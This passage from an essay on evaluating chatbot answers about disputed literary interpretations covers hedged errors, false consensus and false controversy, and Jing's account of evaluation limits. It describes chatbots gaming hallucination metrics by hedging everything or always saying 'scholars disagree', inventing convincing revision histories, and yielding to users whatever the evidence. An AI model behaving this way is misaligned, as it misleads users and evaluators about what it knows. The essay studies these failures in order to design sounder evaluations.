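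The evaluator should count hedged errors separately. "Brooks may have agreed with Bateson" isn't a confident error, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. But if the results leave out hedged errors, a chatbot can get a hallucination rate of zero by putting "perhaps" before every claim. The evaluator should also count needless hedges on things anyone can look up, such as "the poem may mention trees". Kalai and colleagues concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't cover all the ways people express doubt.

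### False consensus and false controversy

A chatbot can also avoid errors by saying almost nothing. The answer "Critics have interpreted this poem in many ways, and each reader must decide" is true, so its hallucination rate is zero, but it doesn't help the user. A rubric can deal with this by requiring the answer to name the main readings, say who holds them and give the evidence for each.

The criteria in *MoReBench* penalise a similar habit. The paper reports that Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32.3% of the criteria for helping someone through a dilemma, while the small model Qwen3 30B met 63.1%. These figures are for the reasoning that models write before they answer, so they don't show that the final answers were equally empty.

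False consensus presents a disputed matter as settled, as when a chatbot wrote that all critics now find Wordsworth's ending consoling. False controversy does the opposite, as in "Historians disagree about whether the Council of Nicaea ordered parents to baptise babies by the eighth day." Both misstate what a group of people think, so an evaluator can mark them as misattributions.

Penalising only false consensus would reward chatbots for calling everything disputed. Suppose a test has ten settled questions and ten disputed ones. A chatbot gains a point for describing the state of opinion correctly and loses one for false consensus (calling a disputed question settled), but nothing for false controversy (calling a settled question disputed). If it says "scholars disagree" every time, it scores 10. A careful chatbot that is right about seven questions of each type scores 14 − 3 = 11, only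 one point more. If false controversy also loses a point, the careful chatbot scores 14 − 6 = 8 and the one that always says "scholars disagree" scores 10 − 10 = 0.

Someone still has to decide which questions are settled. One dissenter should not be enough to make a question disputed, because nearly every question would then qualify. Sykes Davies argued that "she" in Wordsworth's poem is the speaker's spirit, but an answer that gave this reading as much space as those of Brooks and Bateson would mislead the reader about how much support it has. The evaluator could record how widely critics hold each reading, as a soft label does, and accept an answer such as "most critics think she is a dead girl, though Sykes Davies disagreed".

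### When every citation passes

As Jing warned, an interpretation can be weak even when its sources are genuine. Suppose a chatbot defends Bateson's reading and concludes that the ending of the shorter poem is consoling. All its quotations are accurate, including lines from "Tintern Abbey", but it never mentions the line "No motion has she now, no force", which is some of the best evidence for Brooks's reading. Its hallucination rate is zero, because every claim about a source is well supported and critics defend its conclusion.

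Jing argues that passing an evaluation does not establish an answer's interpretation. In Jing's account, every evaluation works within an "evaluation contract", which fixes the materials, task, criteria, conclusions that a pass allows, and what counts as failure. A pass is informative, but only within those limits. Jing calls it "standing substitution" when someone uses a genuine pass as the main reason for a stronger claim, without adding new evidence or mentioning the original limits. For example, a university might announce that a chatbot "has settled the meaning of Wordsworth's poem" because all its citations were genuine.

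Jing suggests spotting this by putting the original limits back into the later claim and checking whether it has to be narrowed. "All the quotations checked by our program were accurate" passes this test, but "the meaning is settled" does not. Similarly, a scholar may correctly count how often two words occur together in old books, then announce a change in how people thought. The count doesn't support that conclusion until the scholar has examined what the words meant and which kinds of books they came from.

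A critic could answer Jing by proposing better rubrics, but these help only when the evaluator already knows the important counterevidence. A criterion that says "discusses the line about motion and force" would take points from the one-sided answer. It wouldn't help with evidence that the rubric's author overlooked, or with a new document that changes what scholars think needs explaining. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which builds its criteria from several expert reports on the same type of subject, also separates completeness from the validity of an argument. Its general rules for judging validity need more testing before they can count towards a score.

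Jing's argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often AI answers with accurate citations ignore contrary evidence. Jing accepts that many human essays would fail the standard the argument sets. A student who wants one possible reading of a poem doesn't need an established interpretation, and Jing doesn't object to a chatbot offering such a reading if it labels the reading as a candidate and states its limits.

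### Could Jing's requirements be measured?

Jing proposes five public requirements for keeping an interpretation open to correction. The measures in this table are suggestions, because Jing doesn't offer the requirements as a benchmark or a pre-publication checklist.

| Requirement | What an evaluator could measure | What would still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| State the materials and versions used, and whether others can access them | The share of citations with an edition and a location that a second person can open | Whether the author left out something important |
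| Record facts, system outputs and the researcher's interpretation separately | How often two people give a sentence the same label | Where description ends and interpretation begins |
| Make failure, downgrading, suspension and withdrawal take effect | Whether a conclusion changes after contrary evidence appears | How much it should change |
| Give the evaluation's terms version numbers and revise them when new material requires it | Whether there is a dated record of changes and rescored results | Whether the changes were justified |
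| Name who makes the judgment, explains it and can withdraw it, and state the role of AI text | Whether a named person answers a documented objection, and how soon | Whether the explanation is any good |

The requirement about materials is the easiest to measure, and checks for fabricated citations already cover part of it. The requirements about versions and responsibility apply mainly to researchers, publishers and benchmark designers, so a chatbot can't meet them by itself in a single conversation. A language model can also easily write a convincing list of limitations or a history of revisions that never took place, and Jing warns that such records can become part of the finished appearance.

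The requirement about failure is harder to fake if the evaluator tests the chatbot's behavior. The evaluator could collect 50 answers that defend one reading of a text, then reply to 25 with a genuine passage that counts against the reading and to the other 25 with an irrelevant passage of the same length. A chatbot that weighs evidence should qualify its conclusion much more often after the contrary passages. If it backed down after 20 of the contrary passages but also after 18 of the irrelevant ones, it would mostly be giving way to the user.
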